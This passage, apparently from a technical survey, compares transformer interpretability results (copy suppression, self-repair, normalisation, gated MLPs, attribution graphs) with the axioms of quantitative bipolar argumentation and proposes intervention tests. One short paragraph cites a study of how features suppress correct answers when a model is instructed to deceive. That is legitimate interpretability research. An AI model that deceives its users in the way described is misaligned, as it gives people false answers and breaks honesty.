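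An S-Inhibition Head therefore weakens the link between "John" and a Name Mover. In a QBAF, arguments can attack other arguments but not the links between them. One workaround is to add the argument "the Name Mover copies John", which supports "John", and have the S-Inhibition Heads attack it. Like the earlier repair of the identity parade, this requires knowing about the mechanism before drawing the graph.

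### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) changed the interpretation of the negative heads in *Copy Suppression*, which studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of one type of sentence. They found that the head suppresses mistaken copying of earlier words. For example, in "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely.

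Two tests on the head's weights support this account. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends only to that token in an idealised setting, the token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 96% of tokens, the head attends most strongly to an earlier appearance of the token when the model is predicting it.

McDougall and colleagues then disabled everything the head does except copy suppression. By their measure, which compares how much the model's predictions change with and without this mechanism, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect. Removing all of the head's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which is consistent with the hedging explanation. But McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason such heads form.

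Head 10.7 lowers the score for "Mary" because the Name Movers have already copied that name, and it would lower the score for a wrong answer for the same reason. Saying that the head attacks the right answer is therefore true of the sentences about Mary and John but misleading as a general description. An argument graph drawn from one task would show the correct sign for that task but give the wrong idea of what the head does.

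Because the head depends on earlier predictions, the Name Movers both support "Mary" directly and activate the head that attacks it. If they add 3 to the logit and this causes the head to subtract 1, their total effect is 2. The suppression was too weak to change GPT-2 small's top answer in this task, but the structure doesn't guarantee that extra support will always help. If each additional unit of support caused more than one unit of suppression, strengthening a supporter would lower the logit for "Mary", even though every edge still satisfied monotonicity.

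The unanimous identifications at the police parade had a similar double effect. The head also contributes to self-repair because it depends on earlier predictions, so removing the Name Movers leaves it with less to suppress.

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium but only weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, so it is less clear how far the finding generalises.

### When the prompt contradicts a known fact

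Attack is easy to see when two sources of information conflict. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete the sentence by copying "Google" from the prompt or by recalling "Apple". GPT-2 small gave the copied answer 96% of the time.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 appeared again, together making up about 70% of the total contribution in favour of "Apple" over "Google". They did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, not by promoting "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

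In an argument graph, these heads attack "Google". It is tempting to redraw the attack as support for "Apple", because the two answers compete. A replication shows why this would be a mistake. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, rephrased the second sentence as a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" They then strengthened the two heads in GPT-2 small as before. Over 4,329 questions, the answers were:

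| | Recalled fact | Copied from the prompt | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| After | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The copied answer lost 1,996 cases, but the recalled fact gained only 593 of them. The other 1,403 went to different answers, because attacking the copied answer helped all the competing answers, including the recalled fact.

Rephrasing the prompts as questions also had a large effect on its own, raising GPT-2 small's rate of factual answers from 5% to 50%. The original format probably encouraged copying, because it repeated the first sentence almost word for word.

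Ortu and colleagues had intended to include only facts that each model knew, but when Dotsinski and colleagues replicated the study, they found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main findings held after they fixed this. The intervention worked best for cars and electronics, where a product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". For most other subjects, the model still usually gave the copied answer.

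The results for Llama 3.1 8B were also much weaker. Switching off the head that most favoured the copied answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether the newer model spreads this work over more heads or the method fails to find the important ones. A graph with one or two decisive attackers may therefore suit GPT-2 small better than newer models.

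### Inhibition between features

Heads are large units that often do several jobs, so later work has traced the effects of individual features. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder trained to approximate them using more interpretable features. It then traces how the features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The result resembles a weighted argument graph, because some features excite others and some inhibit them.

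The best example of attack comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked about a person, the model replies by default that it has too little information to answer. If the name is familiar, such as "Michael Jordan", "known entity" features inhibit this refusal, and the model answers.

This fits a QBAF unusually well. The refusal has a high base score, which it keeps unless something attacks it, as stability requires. The "known entity" features attack the refusal, and the refusal attacks answering, so the features strengthen the answer by weakening its attacker. Suppose the refusal has a base score of 0.8, and a feature with strength 0.9 attacks it with a weight of 4. Under the MLP-based semantics, the refusal's strength falls to 0.10.

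The same structure explains some false answers. The name "Andrej Karpathy" (an AI researcher) is familiar enough to activate the "known entity" features, which can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the specific fact the user asked for. This violates no axiom, because the attack weakens its target as it should, but the attacker is stronger than the model's knowledge justifies.

Attribution graphs are surrogates, because the transcoder only approximates the MLP layers. An inhibitory edge is therefore evidence about the original model only to the extent that the approximation is faithful.

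The first version of the method also took attention patterns as given. It could show what a head copied, but not why the head attended to one token rather than another, so a mechanism like S-Inhibition would have been missing from the graph. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and adding the results to attribution graphs.

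An attention head computes how much to attend to a token by multiplying matching entries of a vector at its own position and one at the token's position, then adding up the products. If a feature at one position contributes 2 and its partner at the other contributes 3, the pair adds 6 to the attention score, but it adds 0 if either is absent. Ordinary support edges do not fit such pairs because neither feature has an effect of its own. The joint attacks and supports that Rapberger and colleagues allow would be a better match.

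*Attribution Graph Analysis of Instructed Deception in Large Language Models* (Azmain, 2026), an undergraduate research poster, provides weaker evidence of another joint effect. Azmain found that when a prompt tells a model to deceive, features for the correct answer compete with features that suppress it. The suppressing features overcame the others only as a group, once their combined effect passed a threshold.

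### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, offer a more systematic way to describe such combinations. They treat a model as a graph of components and sort the important edges into three types of gate, according to how several inputs combine at the component that receives them. In their toy model, two heads feed an activation function. Both heads output 1 when they are active, except that the second head outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The receiving component's output is:

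| Active heads | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

If the first row gives the base score, each gate relates differently to the axioms:

- **AND** violates strengthening, because a lone supporter leaves the output at its base score of 0. It also violates strict monotonicity, because adding one head to none changes nothing.
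- **OR** satisfies strengthening here but violates strict monotonicity, because a second head adds nothing to the first. DF-QuAD gives the same four values for two supporters of strength 1 and a base score of 0.
- **ADDER** satisfies both. Its only difficulty is that 2.5 lies outside the usual scale from 0 to 1, so a semantics needs an influence step to bring it back within range.

All three gates satisfy ordinary monotonicity, because adding a head never lowers the output. AND and OR violate the strict axioms, but these violations are not decisive, because a neuron can act as a gate in practice and still satisfy them. For example, a logistic neuron with a bias of −15 and two weights of 10 outputs about 0.0000003 with no inputs, 0.007 with one and 0.993 with both. It is effectively an AND gate, yet it satisfies strict monotonicity and strengthening. An experiment cannot distinguish an effect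 this small from no effect, so finding an AND gate in a real model does not refute the strict axioms. However, the axioms can hold and still be almost no help in judging how much an input matters.

To find the gates in a real model, Chen, Yang and colleagues used two tests. In the first, they ran the model on a normal text and replaced the signal along an edge with the signal from an altered text. In the second, they ran it on the altered text and restored the normal signal. Both tests are necessary because each misses one type of gate. Removing one head from a working pair changes the output of an AND gate from 1 to 0 but leaves an OR gate at 1. Restoring one head when neither is active changes the output of an OR gate from 0 to 1 but leaves an AND gate at 0. An ADDER gate responds to both tests.

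They applied the method to GPT-2 small on three tasks, including the sentences about Mary and John. A further check on the Mary and John task supported the labels. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but considerably more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, although this is close to how the method defines an OR edge.

The gates also corresponded to roles in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, so they could replace each other. AND gates combined heads with different functions. For example, a Name Mover needed input from both an S-Inhibition Head and an Induction Head, which helps detect that a name has appeared before. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, and one of them combined the three Name Movers.

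This suggests that components affect the output mainly through addition in these tasks, with AND and OR gates playing a smaller part. But it doesn't establish what share of a model's edges is additive, because the proportions depended heavily on the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of the three edge types, while another found far more ADDER edges. The labels also depend on the assumption that the two tests should select equally many edges. If one test selects too few, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong category.

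The larger problem for an argument graph is that the sorting ignores signs. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed when they altered an edge, without recording whether the right answer became more or less likely. A negative head and a Name Mover could therefore both appear as inputs to an ADDER gate, even though one attacks "Mary" and the other supports it. The method also has no separate category for an input that raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, as in the "exclusive or" network, so it could not identify the kind of interaction that most clearly violates monotonicity.

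## Where does transformer arithmetic break the axioms?

Components add their vectors to the residual stream, but computing those vectors also involves averaging in attention, division in normalisation, and multiplication in many MLP layers. Examples small enough to check by hand show that each of these operations can make a supporter (here, a component or token whose own contribution is positive) lower the output.

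### Attention takes an average

Softmax turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average of the tokens' contributions. The table shows illustrative results for tokens with equal attention scores. Each number on the left is what a token would contribute to a logit if the head attended only to that token.

| Tokens | Head's output | Axiom that fails |
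|---|---|---|
| +4 | 4 | |
| +4 and +1 | 2.5 | Monotony: adding a supporter lowers the output |
| +4 and 0 | 2 | Neutrality: adding a token that contributes nothing has an effect |
| +4, +1 and −1 | 1.33 | Franklin: an equal supporter and attacker do not cancel |
| −3 | −3 | |
| −3 and −1 | −2 | Monotony: adding an attacker raises the output |

In the second row, the first token's weight drops from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the output by 2, and the new token adds only 0.5. This is the averaging rule from the earlier discussion of monotonicity, except that the model learns the weights. Only a weak form of balance still holds, in which the output is positive exactly when the weighted contributions add up to more than zero.

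Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive how the output responds to a small increase in one token's attention score. Their formula simplifies to the token's weight times its contribution minus the current average, or weight × (contribution − average). For the illustrative pair +4 and +1, that is 0.5 × (4 − 2.5) = 0.75 for the first token and 0.5 × (1 − 2.5) = −0.75 for the second. More attention to a token therefore raises the output only if the token's contribution is above the average. By contrast, if the second token's contribution rises from 1 to 2 while the weights stay fixed, the output rises from 2.5 to 3, as reinforcement requires.

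The row with the 0 probably has a counterpart in real models, because their heads often attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the first token drew at least 30% of the attention in 55% of an original GPT-2 model's heads. When that token carries no information about the answer, attention to it dilutes the influence of the tokens that do.

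Averaging can also hide a supporter's importance. Edin and colleagues give the example of two tokens that each contribute 1 and share the attention equally, while a third contributes 0 and gets almost no attention. If an experimenter suppresses one of the first two scores, softmax shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if the experimenter suppresses both. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and it works like the OR gates found in circuits. They found it in every input they examined. The average count per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets, although these counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience.

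### Normalisation divides by everything

For example, a residual stream with two entries, (2, 0), has a root mean square of 1.41. RMSNorm divides the stream by this value, so the first entry becomes 1.41. If a component adds (0.5, 3) to the original stream, the stream becomes (2.5, 3), its root mean square rises to 2.76, and the normalised first entry falls to 0.91. The component added 0.5 to the first entry but lowered its normalised value, because it added much more to the second entry and so increased the divisor.

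Support can also have no effect. Adding (2, 0) to (2, 0) doubles both the stream and the divisor, so the reading stays at 1.41 and strict monotonicity fails. More generally, rescaling the last hidden state leaves the normalised output unchanged, a property that Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) use in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*.

The damage is limited because the final normalisation divides every logit by the same positive number. This changes the size of the logits, and so the model's confidence, but not which logit is largest. If the two axes of the illustration are the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", the new component moves them from 1.41 and 0 to 0.91 and 1.09. "Rome" now leads, as it would without normalisation, when the logits would be 2.5 and 3. Someone who only asks whether "Paris" leads "Rome" can therefore ignore the final divisor.

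This needs qualifying for LayerNorm, which adds a learned shift after dividing. For example, if two answers score 3 and 1 before the division and the shift adds 0 and 1.5, a divisor of 1 gives final scores of 3 and 2.5, but a divisor of 2 gives 1.5 and 2, so the second answer now scores higher. Normalisation earlier in the network can also change the answer, because the rescaled values then pass through attention and activation functions.

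Some neurons seem to work mainly through the divisor. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large weights but push all the logits by nearly the same amount. They therefore contribute close to nothing directly to the contrast between any two answers, but they shrink every contrast by enlarging the stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages. This made the original model's predictions worse but made no difference in a version without LayerNorm. An argument graph of direct contributions to the contrast would show these neurons as neutral, wrongly implying that they have no effect.

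### Activations that dip and gates that reverse

The correspondence between neurons and arguments assumed an activation function that never falls as its input rises. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below it. As the input rises from very negative values, GELU's output starts near 0, falls further below 0, and then climbs. For example, an illustrative neuron with a total input of −2 has an output of −0.05. A supporter that adds 1.25 raises the input to −0.75 but lowers the output to −0.17.

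This violation is small because GELU's dip is only 0.17 deep, although large outgoing weights can magnify it. Models also appear to perform as well without the dip. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained models of GPT-2's size with LeakyReLU, which always rises with its input, in place of GELU. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.1969, compared with 3.1973 for an otherwise similar model with GELU.

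Multiplication causes much more trouble. Many newer models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, passes one of them (the gate) through an activation function, and multiplies the result by the other. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, list the formulas for four models. Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral use SiLU, a close relative of GELU, and Gemma 2 uses GELU itself. In all four, the second sum is linear, so it can be negative. With SiLU, some illustrative outputs are:

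| | Second sum = 1 | Second sum = 0 | Second sum = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's input = 2 | 1.76 | 0 | −1.76 |
| Gate's input = 3 | 2.86 | 0 | −2.86 |

A component that raises the gate's input from 2 to 3 supports the neuron in the first column, does nothing in the second, and attacks it in the third. The effect depends on what other components wrote to the second sum. No fixed label for the component satisfies monotonicity, for the same reason as in the "exclusive or" network. Here the reversal can be of any size.

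Attention scores come from a similar product, between a query vector at one position and a key vector at another. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting either to zero removes the full 180, so attributing to each factor the loss it causes gives a total of 360, twice the product. The usual gradient method makes the same error when both factors depend on the same input. Their correction halves the gradient at each product. They admit that this is crude, because a component may affect the query much more than the key.

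### Removing a supporter may change little

If a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, removing the head often lowers that logit by much less than 2 because of self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so the head in the illustration would appear to be worth 0.6 instead of 2. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout, a training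 method that randomly switches off parts of a network, as a possible cause of such backups, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

Removing whole layers is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models read ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the right answer's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several model families but varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a supporter raised the logit. Ordinary monotonicity permits a small loss when a supporter is removed, but not a gain.

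Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and the smaller divisor then enlarges everything that remains. With *S* and *S′* for the divisors before and after, Rushing and Nanda write:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

In an illustrative case where the logit is 15, a head contributes 0.2, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.20. Removing the head therefore raises the logit by about 0.1, even though the head is a supporter. Rushing and Nanda observed such gains for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could compensate. They attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation and some of the rest to small sets of MLP neurons.

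In the sentences about Mary and John, backup heads can mask much of the loss of other heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had raised their joint contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. When they removed only the Name Movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead shrank by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups were compensating.

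Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, because both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with and without the Name Movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect increases when the Name Movers are removed. Given a random documented backup and a random other head, it ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

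### Backups or counterweights?

A removal experiment compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on after damage from a component that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal in steps. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that account for more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They then adjusted these core neurons on a scale where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite version of the statement, and 0 is halfway between.

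For most of the later parts they tested, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

contribution = own part + slope × dose

For example, a neuron with an own part of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5 contributes −1 at the normal dose, +0.5 when the signal is gone, and +2 when it is reversed. The neuron follows the same rule at all three doses, though it can look as if it is compensating for the lost signal. Of 81 directions (single neurons or similar small units) that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative slope counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The share of counterweights may not be typical, because they tested only directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. On the Mary and John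 task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

This makes self-repair easier to draw as an argument graph. The core supports the verdict but also strengthens an attacker of the verdict, much as the Name Movers activate the copy-suppressing head. Weakening the core then weakens the attacker too, so the graph needs no special repair mechanism. But the counterweight in the illustration changes from attacker to supporter as the dose falls, so the label "attacker" is only valid near the normal dose.

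Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because swapping a signal for its opposite may not shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

Their scale also shows that "removing" a component can be a misleading description of setting it to 0. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 is then a dose of −4, which is a strong push towards "false".

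### Why directionality survives

Because of self-repair, a small change in the output after removing a component does not show that the component contributed little or that no edge exists. Self-repair does not violate directionality, because every component that compensates lies downstream of the removed one and upstream of the output.

McGrath and colleagues treat the network's computation graph as its causal graph, with an edge wherever one quantity enters the calculation of another. An intervention in layer 18 can change layer 20 but not layer 17, and a change at one token position cannot affect earlier positions. The order of computation guarantees this for any weights, so directionality in the full graph is as uninformative as it was for logistic networks. It becomes informative when a graph omits edges. If a graph shows the Name Movers and their backups as separate supporters of "Mary",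 with no path between them, then removing the Name Movers should leave the backups unchanged. The measured rise from 0.57 to 1.68 contradicts that.

Whether directionality holds also depends on what counts as a component's strength. In the normalisation example, let one head write (2, 0) and another head in the same layer write (0.5, 3). Before the division, the first head's contribution along the first axis is 2 regardless of the second head. After the division, it is 1.41 without the second head and 0.72 with it, although neither head feeds into the other. The shared divisor breaks directionality, as the graph-wide divisor did in the modified quadratic energy model.

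### Transformers without normalisation

If normalisation gets in the way, it can be removed from the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed number, which turns the LayerNorm into a linear map. They did this one layer at a time, training the model briefly after each step so that it could adjust. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On web text similar to the original training data, the largest model had a loss of 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. For the smallest model, the corresponding losses were 3.080 and 3.013.

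They then compared direct logit attribution, which holds the final divisor fixed, with the result of subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. In the original GPT-2 small, the two differed by 49% of the average effect, so holding the divisor fixed gives a poor approximation of a head's direct effect. In the model without LayerNorm, they agreed exactly, as they must when the last step is linear.

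Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the activation from another. Researchers had expected removing LayerNorm to make these estimates much more accurate, but the errors stayed about as large. Other nonlinear steps must therefore cause most of the errors, and attention and the MLP layers are the obvious candidates.

The altered models are also more confident than the originals, partly because their confidence neurons no longer work, and the largest one made extremely overconfident errors on a few unusual texts. An argument graph of an altered model is therefore evidence about a model similar to the original, rather than about the original itself.

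Kanavalau and colleagues removed normalisation more gently, by fading out all the chosen layers together during training. In small models trained on children's stories, removing it everywhere except before the logits raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing the final normalisation as well gave similar losses but was less stable. Without it, a model that already gives the right token the highest logit can reduce its loss by scaling up all its logits, and they had to add a penalty to stop this. Their more stable version keeps the final normalisation, so it still has the error in direct logit attribution. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports a related benefit from training small transformers without RMSNorm, where differences between components under ablation were clearer than in versions with normalisation.

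Somani came closest to building a model that suits its explanation. He removed LayerNorm, which raised the loss by only 0.0087, and then replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs that determine where to attend. A three-edge circuit then closed quotation marks correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and a solver proved that each edge was necessary on some of them. But this circuit belongs to a model that Somani built for the purpose. For a very similar task with brackets, the extracted circuit matched exactly only when it kept all 144 heads. His sparse attention function also averages, so the illustrative 4 would still drop to 2.5.

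### Freezing what interacts

Most researchers leave the model unchanged and freeze the awkward quantities while analysing one prompt. Attribution graphs, for example, freeze attention patterns and normalisation divisors. In the illustrative head with tokens +4 and +1, fixing both weights at 0.5 gives contributions of 2 and 0.5. These add up to the output, a token that contributes nothing has no effect, and raising either token's contribution raises the output. Neutrality, monotonicity and the weighted form of balance therefore hold again.

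The frozen graph correctly predicts what would happen if the second token's content changed while the head kept attending as before, but not what would happen if the head stopped attending to that token. In the latter case, subtracting the token's contribution of 0.5 from 2.5 suggests an output of 2, but the real output would be 4. Edin and colleagues object to fixing attention weights because doing so discards information about why the head attended where it did. Later work on attribution graphs recovers some of this information by explaining attention through pairs of features.

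Freezing the divisor has worked better. Edin and colleagues hold it constant when computing gradients. They also halve gradients at products and flatten the softmax to expose attention self-repair. Their method averaged 2.13 on a benchmark that scores how well the selected circuits preserve a model's performance, compared with 1.56 for the best other method with complete results. In tests that scored input words instead of circuits, leaving the divisor unfrozen made the results worse for most models and datasets, though one Qwen model often did better that way on one of the two measures.

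The same approximation is off by 49% in one study and helpful in another because the studies have different aims. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues want to measure the effect of subtracting one head from the final stream, which includes the rescaling of everything else. Edin and colleagues want to find components that matter jointly, and rescaling makes each of them look less important than it is. Edin and colleagues also say that the right choice depends on the causal question.

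### Richer argument graphs

The other reply is to keep the interactions and change the formalism, for example by using the joint attacks and supports of Rapberger and colleagues. In their example, a forecast of bad weather and the absence of friends together count against a picnic, though neither does so alone. One simple way to compute the strength of a joint attack is to multiply the strengths of the arguments in the set. Two arguments of strength 1 then produce an attack of strength 1, while arguments of strength 0.1 and 0.2 produce an attack of strength 0.02.

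This suits AND gates well. A lone input violated strengthening because it was a supporter but had no effect. As part of a set, it is no longer a supporter by itself, so the axiom does not apply to it. Rapberger and colleagues prove that their semantics satisfies adapted versions of balance and monotonicity. It also converged in 90% of their synthetic tests, compared with about 70% for a baseline using ordinary QBAFs, although convergence is not a concern for a single forward pass.

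Query-key products fit the axioms less neatly because both factors can be negative. A query value of −2 and a key value of −3 multiply to +6, while −2 and +3 give −6. One could split each feature into a positive and a negative argument and draw four joint relations for every query-key pair, two supporting and two attacking. With 100 query features and 100 key features, one attention score would need 40,000 relations. A single feature would then belong to both supporting and attacking sets, so a reader could no longer use monotonicity to infer the direction of its total effect.

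Gating requires a way for one argument to weaken the link between two others. *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks* (Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2026) provides the first gradual semantics for graphs in which arguments can attack attacks. Each argument and attack starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and the semantics gives each argument a strength and each attack a degree of seriousness. For example, in a discussion about replacing a washing machine, someone objects that the machine works again thanks to a repair website. Someone else replies that the website is unreliable. This reply challenges the objection's relevance, so the graph shows it as an attack on the objection's attack.

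A similar graph can represent the S-Inhibition Heads if its topic is Mary's lead over John. Copying "John" attacks that lead, and the S-Inhibition Heads attack that attack, so the earlier workaround with an extra argument is unnecessary. Amgoud and colleagues set out sixteen principles for such graphs, some of which extend older axioms to attacks on attacks. The semantics they tested settled in fewer than 20 rounds of updating, even on large graphs.

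Their framework has no supports, so it cannot represent the Name Movers' contribution to "Mary". They mention an earlier framework that combines supports, joint attacks and attacks on attacks, but they report that their own semantics for higher-order attacks is the first gradual one. With attacks on supports, one could draw softmax by letting every token attack the support that each other token gives the output, but 1,000 tokens would require 999,000 such attacks in one head at one position. An attack on a link can at most cancel it, so it can represent a gate that closes, as in the middle column of the table of gated outputs, but not a component that turns from a supporter into an attacker, as in the last column.

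## How can the axioms be tested by intervening on a model?

An argument graph that includes attacks on attacks and joint supports can describe more of a transformer, but it can still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an attribution graph in which a feature for "Texas" becomes active before the model answers "Austin". The graph alone is a hypothesis about how the model gets from the prompt to the answer. It became a finding when researchers manipulated the feature and the original model answered "Sacramento". Balance, monotonicity and directionality also give us hypotheses to test by intervention, if we read them as claims about the network rather than about the graph's formula.

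### From an axiom to an experiment

In their main evaluations, Ayoobi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did not change anything inside the network. An intervention test would take six steps:

1. **Fix the topic.** A logit difference works well, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".
2. **Map arguments to components.** State which head, layer or feature each argument stands for, and at which token position.
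3. **Set labels and strengths** without looking at the results of the interventions.
4. **Write down the predictions,** with a tolerance for small discrepancies.
5. **Intervene on the original model.**
6. **Count the violations** of each axiom separately.

The third step prevents circularity. If a researcher classifies a head as an attacker because removing it raised the topic's value, the same removal cannot also confirm that classification. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) avoids this by choosing groups of heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another. It studies how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from examples, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. "Reader" heads copy the label that fits the new sentence, and "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label. The topic is the margin, the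 log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

The fifth step matters because many graphs describe a replacement model rather than the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, points out that an experiment on the replacement agrees with the graph by definition, since the graph came from the replacement. The replacement model in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes error terms that make it behave exactly like the original on one chosen input, so agreement on that input isn't evidence for the graph either.

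Under **monotonicity**, scaling a supporter's output down should not raise the topic's strength, and scaling it up should not lower it. The reverse holds for attackers. When Gao and Gao doubled the output of three readers, the margin on prompts with rare words as labels rose by 0.40, compared with 0.04 for three random heads. Multiplying by four still raised the margin, but multiplying by eight lowered it by 0.56. This formally violates the axiom, but ordinary prompts are unlikely to produce outputs eight times their normal size. A fair test would stay within the range a component covers on real prompts and try several sizes, because removing the component entirely can miss a dip at intermediate sizes.

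To test **balance**, the experimenter removes a supporter and an attacker of equal strength, which should leave the topic's strength unchanged. Exact matches are rare, so it is usually easier to remove the weaker one and reduce the stronger one by the same amount. Removing every attacker and supporter at once tests stability, since the topic should then return to its base score.

**Directionality** also predicts no change, but for a component that has no path to the topic in the surrogate. The axiom can't fail in the model's full computation graph, but a surrogate omits most of that graph's connections. If the output changes when the unlinked component does, the surrogate lacks an edge that it needs. Of these tests, only directionality checks for completeness, because monotonicity and balance only test edges already in the surrogate. A surrogate with only one correctly labelled head, for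 example, would pass the monotonicity test.

The test is informative only if the unlinked component could affect the output. An attention head at a later token position can't, so it passes automatically. In *Latent Debate*, every argument has a path to the final answer, so no intervention could reveal a missing path if that answer is the topic. An intermediate hidden state would be a better topic, because the graph omits some of the model's connections between such states.

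When an argument represents several merged neurons, the experimenter has to decide before the test whether to change all of them or only some. In the earlier example, SpArX merges two identical neurons whose outgoing weights are 2 and −1. The merged argument's support label correctly predicts that scaling up both neurons raises the output, but it is wrong for the second neuron, which lowers the output when scaled up alone.

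### An example with three heads

Suppose a graph gives a logit difference a base score of 0.5, which comes from the rest of the model, and three heads contribute +2.0, +1.5 and −1.0. The total is 3.0. A fourth head, D, has no path to the topic in the graph. With a tolerance of 0.2, some invented results are:

| Intervention | Graph predicts | Model gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A (+2.0) | 1.0 | 2.4 | Monotonicity holds |
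| Remove B (+1.5) | 1.5 | 1.6 | Monotonicity holds |
| Remove C (−1.0) | 4.0 | 3.7 | Monotonicity holds |
| Halve A and remove C | 3.0 | 3.4 | Balance fails |
| Change D | 3.0 | 2.6 | Directionality fails |
| Remove A, B and C | 0.5 | 0.9 | Stability fails |

All three signs are right, so someone who tested only monotonicity would report a perfect score. But removing A lowers the topic by 0.6 instead of 2.0, perhaps because of self-repair. The balance test can detect this discrepancy. Halving A and removing C should cancel, since the first lowers the total direct contribution by 1.0 and the second raises it by 1.0. If halving A lowers the topic by only 0.3 and removing C raises it by 0.7, the topic rises by 0.4.

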